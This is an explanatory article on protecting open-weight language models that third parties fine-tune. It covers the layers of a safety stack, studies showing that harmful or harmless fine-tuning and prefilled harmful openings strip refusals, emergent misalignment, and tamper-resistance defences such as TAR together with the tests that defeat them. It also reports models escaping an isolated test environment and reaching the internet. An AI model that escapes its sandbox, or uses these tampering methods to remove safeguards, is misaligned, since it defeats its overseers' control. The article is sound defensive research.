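# Safety measures for open-weight models that third parties have fine-tuned

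## What is a safety stack, and which parts of it come with published weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China release large language models this way. OpenAI, which offers most of its models only as a service, released two open-weight models in August 2025. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can protect it with measures ranging from the choice of training data to filters, usage monitoring and account bans, which together make up its safety stack. Much of the stack is software and staff outside the model file, so people who download the file don't get that part. They can also retrain the model, which can weaken the protections still inside it. Anyone who builds on such a model therefore needs to know which protections remain available and what anyone can promise about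 a model that third parties have changed.

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a tendency to decline certain requests, is spread through those weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

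Open-weight releases include less than open-source ones. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires developers to release the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, along with enough detail about the data for others to understand and re-create it. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few recent large language models open to that degree. An open-weight release usually consists of the weights and a licence, and leaves the training data partly or wholly undisclosed.

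Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) costs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For example, one of the model's weight tables might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product is a table of the original size, which the software adds to the frozen one. The two smaller tables hold about 65,500 numbers in total, or 0.4 percent as many as the original, so a small firm can afford the training and can publish the add-on as a small separate file.

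A derivative is a model that someone makes by fine-tuning another model, merging it with others, compressing it or modifying it in some other way. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own.

### Who does what

Five parties matter here. The original developer trains the model and publishes it. A fine-tuner retrains it. A host, such as a cloud provider or Hugging Face, the repository from which many people download open-weight models, runs or distributes models that others made. A deployer puts the model into a product, and an end user uses that product.

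OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint on cybersecurity, similarly distinguishes "inference providers", which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. It asks governments to require developers, inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It does not list fine-tuners separately, although with open weights a fine-tuner is often the last party to have changed the model.

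OpenAI develops, hosts and deploys ChatGPT, so it can operate the whole safety stack. With open weights, different parties can hold these roles. For example, a furniture retailer could download gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, from Hugging Face, fine-tune it with LoRA on old customer-service conversations, and use the result in the chat window on its website. If the retailer then publishes the fine-tuned model for other shops to use, it is a fine-tuner, a deployer and a supplier to those shops. OpenAI may never learn that any of this has happened.

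### A current stack, layer by layer

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it protects its most capable models. It followed an incident in July in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four overlapping protections: alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can step in.

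During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once outside customers have access, it relies on alignment, classifiers (small programs or models that sort text into allowed and not allowed) and investigation after the fact. This is OpenAI's description of its own strictest practice, so it does not show what a typical developer does, but its list of measures is fairly complete. The table adds data selection, which comes before all of these measures, and divides the rest into layers by where each one sits.

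| Layer | What it consists of | Where it lies | What a downloader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Removing dangerous material before training | In the weights | Its full effect, until someone trains the knowledge in |
| Alignment training | Refusals and other intended behaviour | In the weights | Its full effect, until someone retrains the model |
| Pre-release testing | Tests by the developer and outsiders | The developer's process | Written results for the version tested |
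| Isolation | Limits on files, tools and network access | The computers that run the model | At most, advice or sample settings |
| Filters | Classifiers that block prompts, answers or actions | Around the model | A separate filter, if the developer publishes one |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts and human reviewers | The developer's servers | Nothing |
| Account enforcement | Identity checks, restricted access, bans | The developer's servers | Usage rules, without the means to enforce them |
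| Incident response | Investigation, shutdown, rollback, disclosure | The developer's staff and servers | Public notices and perhaps a newer version |

Only the first two layers are built-in safeguards, meaning protections that lie in the weights themselves. One of these is data selection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes developers running keyword filters and classifiers over the training data to remove material on subjects such as weapons development. This method is limited because the same biology that helps a model explain vaccines can help someone modify a pathogen, and because a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless documents. Results so far vary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering greatly reduced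 models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another in which one form of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss.

Later, in alignment training, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The resulting behavior is stored in the weights, so every copy has it, though retraining can weaken or remove it.

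Developers do not seem to trust these two layers very far on their own. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI writes that, at the present state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. That remark concerns models still in research, many of which have not finished their safety training. OpenAI relies more on alignment by the time of release, but even then it keeps classifiers and investigators in place. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely less on limiting what a model knows than on measures applied after deployment, because they can implement and assess the latter more reliably. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over those post-deployment measures.

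A developer can release other material alongside a model's weights, such as its test results. Before a model leaves OpenAI's isolated research environment, the company tests whether it evades safety restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, it adds automated attacks on the safeguards and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. OpenAI also uses the tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

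The developer of an open-weight model can use that gate only once. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company took this into account in its testing. It fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the level it calls "High" capability in either area. That finding is more useful to a downloader than a test of the original model, since it covers some of what a hostile fine-tuner might do. But it doesn't show how the furniture retailer's own version will behave with customers.

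Filters are external safeguards that inspect what goes into a model or comes out of it. A developer can instruct a general language model to judge each message, train a separate guard model, or use an activation monitor, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states instead of its text. Some developers publish their guard models, and a deployer can run one alongside any model. But gpt-oss does not come with the filters that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI tells developers and enterprises that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its own products.

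Isolation, similarly, has to be enforced by the computer running the model, because no setting inside the weights can enforce it. OpenAI puts its research models behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A deployer can build something similar, and has good reason to if its model can issue refunds or run code.

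**On the developer's servers.** The remaining layers depend on seeing how people and models behave over time, and on being able to intervene. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI could not do any of this on a computer it does not control.

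After public release, monitoring also covers customers. AI agents and human reviewers look for accounts involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or copying a model's abilities. Unlike a filter that checks one message at a time, they can connect evidence from several accounts. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spreads them over several accounts may get past the filter but still leave a pattern in the logs.

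Providers act on those findings through account enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who break the rules or get around the safeguards may lose access. OpenAI also reserves some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities for vetted professionals. The gpt-oss models come with a usage policy too, but OpenAI can't enforce it by closing an account when someone violates it on their own hardware.

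Incident response is the last layer. OpenAI says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it can. Any employee may propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. An outsider who runs gpt-oss can read the disclosures but is responsible for acting on them.

### Why published weights are harder to protect

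Casper and colleagues argue that the openness that makes open-weight models useful also removes the points at which anyone could intervene. In their view, the problem is therefore harder than the table might suggest, and involves more than five or six missing layers that a careful deployer could put back.

Anyone who has the model can disable safeguards that sit outside it. Casper and colleagues consider filters valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial for such a person to switch off. A customer typing into a retailer's chat window cannot remove a filter that runs on the retailer's server, so the filter protects a well-meaning deployer from untrustworthy customers much as it would at OpenAI. It offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to misuse it. Arguments about open-weight safety often go wrong because they conflate these two situations.

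The built-in safeguards are also vulnerable. Clever prompts can defeat them in both open and closed models, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also change its weights. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because the model ran on its own servers, OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the model, which would make it harder to find, but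 existing copies would still work. When OpenAI released the model, it acknowledged that it could not add protections or revoke access if attackers fine-tuned it for harm.

Open-weight models also lack central monitoring. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are and watch for misuse because every request passes through its servers. Requests to an open-weight model don't all pass through one place, and monitoring is especially difficult when people run copies on private hardware. A company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers can monitor those customers and close their accounts, but it can't see anyone else's use, and a customer it bans can run the same weights elsewhere.

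Open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Anyone in this supply chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When harm follows, it is hard to establish who was responsible. It is also hard to find out where models have spread and what people do with them, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

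Casper and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep their weights private. They credit open models with spreading power and research more widely, and note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. They argue for safeguards designed for these conditions, and say that research on such safeguards is limited.

### What the furniture retailer has lost

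The retailer loses safety measures in stages. Once it downloads gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI can no longer monitor how the model is used, enforce account rules or withdraw a faulty model. The retailer also has no filter or isolation until it sets them up. At this point it still has the effects of OpenAI's data selection and alignment training, and test results for the model as downloaded.

Once the retailer fine-tunes the model, the test results describe only its starting point, and nobody has tested the version that will answer customers. Training on conversations about late sofa deliveries is unlikely to teach the model anything about pathogens, so any gap that data selection left in its knowledge probably remains. Its refusals are less certain to survive, and the retailer, which did not intend to weaken them, may not know whether it has.

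At this stage the shop can still rebuild a good deal of the stack. It can install a guard model, keep logs, block abusive customers, deny the chatbot access to the shop's payment system and take the chatbot offline if something goes wrong. This stack would work, but it would be smaller than OpenAI's, with fewer people running it and only the shop's own customers to monitor.

The retailer then publishes the model. The guard model, the logs and the off switch stay on the retailer's servers, just as OpenAI kept its own on its servers. A garden centre that downloads the derivative gets weights that two companies have trained, test results for an earlier version, and whatever the retailer chose to write about its changes. If the retailer later discovers that its model repeats customers' addresses from the old conversations, it can delete the download page and post a warning, but the garden centre's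 copy will keep running.

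## How does fine-tuning weaken a model's built-in safeguards?

Training on the furniture retailer's old conversations about sofas can make its model more likely to answer dangerous requests, even though the conversations contain nothing dangerous. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the new examples, and nothing in that process preserves the rest of its behaviour.

### What the training objective leaves out

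A fine-tuning dataset consists of prompts and the answers that the fine-tuner wants. Call a prompt x and its answer y. The answer is a string of tokens, or text fragments, numbered y₁, y₂ and so on. Training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the dataset:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability the model gives the wanted token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is near 1 and a lot when p is low. The training software calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with more examples.

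The loss is calculated only from the retailer's examples. Suppose two versions of the model predict the staff's replies about deliveries equally well, but one refuses to explain how to build a bomb and the other explains it. Both have the same loss, so the procedure doesn't favour the version that refuses. The same weights help produce both the delivery replies and the refusals, so an update that improves the replies can also change the refusals.

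A fine-tuner can add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

L(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the original weights, D measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the price of moving. If λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the model keeps its old behaviour and learns little about sofas. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes adding a safety or regularisation term of this sort as common practice. There is a price, though: Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much safety and new capability a fine-tuner can have at once, even with methods that take safety into account.

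### Why the first few words matter so much

The fine-tuning loss explains why refusals can change, but not why they change so quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced much of that fragility to the opening words of an answer. They compared chat versions of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their base versions, which had no safety training. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how differently the two predicted each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which showed that alignment training had mainly changed how answers begin.

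Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers started the base Llama 2 model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent without any further training, because a refusal usually follows those words in ordinary text. Chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests gave harmful answers more than half the time when the researchers wrote a long enough harmful opening for them.

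Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only how the answer opens. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token, so pushing the first factor close to zero makes the product tiny even if the second doesn't change. The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. When training instead scores the model's own answers, those answers soon all open with a refusal, so the model hardly ever produces the harmful continuation that a low score could discourage.

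Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the loss was highest at the first tokens, so training changed their probabilities most. After six updates, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Because the answers in harmless data also open with help instead of "I cannot", fine-tuning on them probably has a similar but weaker effect.

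The 2024 team then built a penalty aimed at those opening tokens. It multiplies each token's share of the update by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

r is the token's probability in the fine-tuned model divided by its probability in the original, and β sets how strictly to limit the change. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before. With the team's settings, w is then about 0.02 if the token is among the second to fifth in the answer, and about 0.89 if it comes later. The opening almost stops changing while the rest of the answer goes on learning.

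The constraint worked well on the Llama 2 chat model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a summarisation task raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 percent, while constrained fine-tuning held it to 3.2 percent with nearly the same summarisation score. Even when trained on 100 harmful examples, the constrained model gave harmful answers only 4.6 percent of the time. The constraint reduced performance more on school mathematics, where 37.4 percent of answers were correct, against 41.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. The Gemma model hardly needed the constraint, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks barely weakened its refusals. But whoever runs the training chooses the loss, so a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can impose the constraint on customers, while someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

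Researchers still work from the explanation that alignment is concentrated in the first tokens, which *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats as known. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists others, which may compete with this explanation or complement it. They include that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that models revert towards what they learned from their much larger original training data, and that the outcome depends on how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the alignment data.

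*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that even if the first training updates avoid the directions in which safety is sensitive, the curvature of the loss can steer later updates into them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does sixteen times the damage. Refusal rates are a poor test of this law because they can reach their limit after very little training.

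### Accidental weakening

The retailer and an attacker can fine-tune a model with the same loss function and remove the same refusals, but they go about it differently. The retailer wants a good chatbot, so it trains on harmless data, stops when the chatbot works, and would willingly add a penalty term if told to. An attacker chooses data for its effect, tries again after a failure, and leaves the penalty term out. Studying the retailer's risk therefore requires experiments that measure what typically happens, while studying the risk from an attacker requires experiments that look for the worst that can happen.

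*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes both deliberate and accidental weakening of safeguards. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without seeing the weights. In the deliberate case, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent, for less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3 to 50 percent. The team also made examples with no openly harmful content that had a similar effect, and none of the moderation tools it tried flagged them.

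Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, which surprised people more than the effect of harmful data. One pass through a widely used set of general instructions and answers raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama 2. Protection against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning eroded more than protection in other categories. Training settings more aggressive than the official ones generally weakened the safeguards further.

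These were 2023 models. Later studies do not show that developers have since fixed the problem, although their results vary much more. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports safety losses in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment and code, and treats them as a case of forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which used two small open models and harmless instruction data, finds that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent.

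Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, varied the amount of harmless data and the training method for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied the language of the data. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of an AI model, translated them into eight other languages, and produced or tested 357 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The table gives some of the results. The three studies did not all use the same set of harmful requests, so changes within a row mean more than comparisons between rows.

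| Study | Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
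| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | 1,000 English examples, LoRA | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,000 English examples, LoRA | 83.2% | 69.8% |

The 100 examples that produced the alarming 75.4 percent figure also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55 percent. A developer would probably notice that drop, and most people would reject the fine-tuning run.

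The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model would have passed an ordinary quality check. Its share of harmful answers rose to 44.8 percent, but it kept nearly all of its general knowledge (a score of 65.3 percent).

Screening the harmless examples helps only somewhat. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, but after fine-tuning on them, more than half of the model's answers to harmful requests were still harmful. They found that the model's internal signal favouring refusal was still there, but a stronger signal favouring compliance overrode it. Starting the answer with a fixed apology, without retraining, cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one version of the model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. This fits the 2024 finding about opening words and suggests that harmless fine-tuning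 overrides refusal more than it erases it.

Hawkins and colleagues found that the direction of the effect varied between models. After fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests rose in some models, held steady in others, and fell in Qwen3-0.6B, possibly because such a small model was losing its ability to answer anything. Gemma-3-4B's compliance barely changed after fine-tuning in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, while its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages. A retailer in Lisbon that fine-tuned the model in Portuguese but tested its safety only in English could wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

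### Deliberate weakening

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a built-in safeguard by changing the model. An attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works best, so a fair test has to do the same. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences designed to withstand tampering.

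The team modified each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and one without. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data in various forms, and the ninth disturbed its internal states while it ran, without changing the weights. For each model and modification, the team searched 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test. Without that cap, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its knowledge, as when Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

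An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added hardening reached 0.86 to 0.90. But the models' starting scores differed. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification, so its high final score is weaker evidence of lost safeguards than the same score would be for a Llama model.

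The hardened versions did little better. One, CRL, lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst case was 0.87, against 0.88 for the unhardened model. Another, TAR, lowered the worst case by a modest 0.12, but even before any tampering it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full range of modifications while keeping the model useful. Some defences, once tuned, did help against a much weaker attack. One cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

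The benchmark measures refusal, and leaves out models that are safe because they lack dangerous knowledge. Its judge gives high scores to convincing answers, even if they are wrong. The figures for harmless fine-tuning come from the most harmful settings found in a search, so they overstate the damage a well-meaning fine-tuner should expect. The team ran a smaller set of tests on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found them about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-weight versions, but this may not hold for the largest open-weight models, which are many times bigger.

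### What a model can do once it stops refusing

A model that agrees to help with a weapon is dangerous only if it knows something useful. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measure two things and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards.

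In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85 percent for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5 percent in most models to as much as 95 percent. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95 percent of the time, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards holding compliance to 5 percent, the scores would be about 0.03 and 0.04, and the two models would look equally safe. The gap between scores with and without safeguards also widened with size in Qwen 2.5. Testing only the released version hides this growth, which is a reason to fine-tune a model for harm before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

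Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough measure of danger. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right 25 percent of the time, so it could get a fair score by agreeing to answer everything. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. They studied two model families, neither with safeguards built to resist tampering. Fine-tuning away the refusals typically also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models.

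### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can also give a model bad behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, sometimes claiming that humans should be enslaved. This differs from lost refusals because the model volunteers harmful views in answer to innocent questions.

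*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the original team also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about their writer's intentions, not just on the code itself. Other researchers have since produced broad misalignment by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

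The leading explanation is that models already contain patterns for many kinds of character, learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area strengthens the villainous ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature resembling a toxic character, and increased or reduced misalignment by turning that feature up or down. In the 2026 work on persona subspaces, blocking a small set of such patterns during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. These patterns were present before fine-tuning, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent.

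*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that matched them. The search retrieved stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Such stories are a plausible origin of these features, but only training a model without the stories could show that they are necessary.

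Fine-tuning can change a model's whole character even when a narrow habit would be enough to fit the training data. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad change is easier for the training process to find. That fits the persona account, since strengthening an existing pattern may take less change than building a rule that applies only to code.

It is less clear how reliably anyone can detect or undo the effect. The 2025 work on persona features found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse it. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact for prompts resembling the original training data. A retailer that fine-tuned its chatbot on old conversations in which staff misled customers about refunds might therefore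 find nothing wrong when it asked general questions, and would need to test the chatbot with complaints about refunds too.

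## Can safeguards survive fine-tuning or be restored afterwards?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try in two ways to make its safeguards survive fine-tuning. It can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Or it can train the finished model so that later attempts to remove the safeguards fail. After release, the developer can do nothing more, but a fine-tuner who has accidentally weakened the safeguards can still try to repair them.

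### Training a model against its own retraining

The best-known attempt to harden a finished model is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). TAR rehearses the attack during training. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for some hundreds of steps, but who won't spend a large share of what the original training cost, since at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards. (A step is one update of the weights, calculated from a batch of examples.)

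TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard is a form of unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose something it knows. Here, the unlearning pushed the model's internal states on hazardous text towards random values. TAR then repeats a cycle 750 times. It fine-tunes a copy of the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measures how much knowledge the copy has regained, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would regain less.

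Written as a formula, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

A is a simulated attack drawn from a set of them, A(θ) is the model after that attack, and E is the average over attacks. L_TR is small when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The second part keeps ordinary ability intact:

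L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θₛ)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting harmless text. The other term measures how far the model's internal states h on that text have moved from those of θₛ, the model before the cycles began.

This is an optimisation with another one inside it, because A(θ) is itself the result of training. An exact solution would have to trace how each of the 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR uses an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights. It then computes the change that would make the attacked copy worse at hazardous text and applies that change directly to the original.

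L_TR worked much better when it rewarded uncertainty than when it was the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. With the reversed loss, which rewards the developer for making the attacker's predictions worse, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell as usual. The replacement trains the model so that, after the attack, it spreads its predictions on hazardous text as evenly as possible over all tokens. With this version, the simulated attacks failed throughout.

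Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. The TAR model scored 28.1 percent before any attack and an average of 35.2 percent after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while models with other unlearning methods returned to between 61 and 66 percent. The chemical and cyber versions of the TAR model resisted the attacks even better, scoring 27.1 and 28.6 percent.

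These gains came with lower accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, which fell by 10.6 percentage points on average and from 67.3 to 54.7 percent in the biology version. A TAR version meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

The results also varied widely around the average of 35.2 percent. Six of the 26 attacks raised the biology score above 50 percent, and the most effective raised it to 68 percent, less than three points below the unprotected model's score. That maximum matters more than the average for judging the risk from an attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not simulated during its training.

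### What independent tests found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method that also tries to turn a model's internal states on harmful material into noise. The tests used the protected models that the methods' inventors had published and, at first, the inventors' own test code.

Whether the attacks succeeded depended heavily on chance. The RepNoise code had given the attack its examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In some settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. With TAR, too, three attacks that had failed in the original tests, or had raised the biology score only to about 45 percent, each raised it above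 60 percent in the best of five runs. Small changes to the training software and schedule made the attacks succeed more consistently.

The first published TAR model scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in the standard test format, but more than 45 percent when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its whole answer. A second version fixed this, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks.

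In their most telling experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a TAR-protected model on unrelated data, which should have taught it nothing about biological weapons. Its score on the hazardous questions still largely recovered, so TAR had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. RepNoise similarly failed after fine-tuning on harmless examples. The researchers suspect that TAR worked in some cases because the first updates of an attack became so large that they wrecked the model.

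Qi and colleagues don't dismiss such defences, but they advise stating narrowly what a defence withstands, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A method that only stops harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusals would be useful to the furniture retailer, even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

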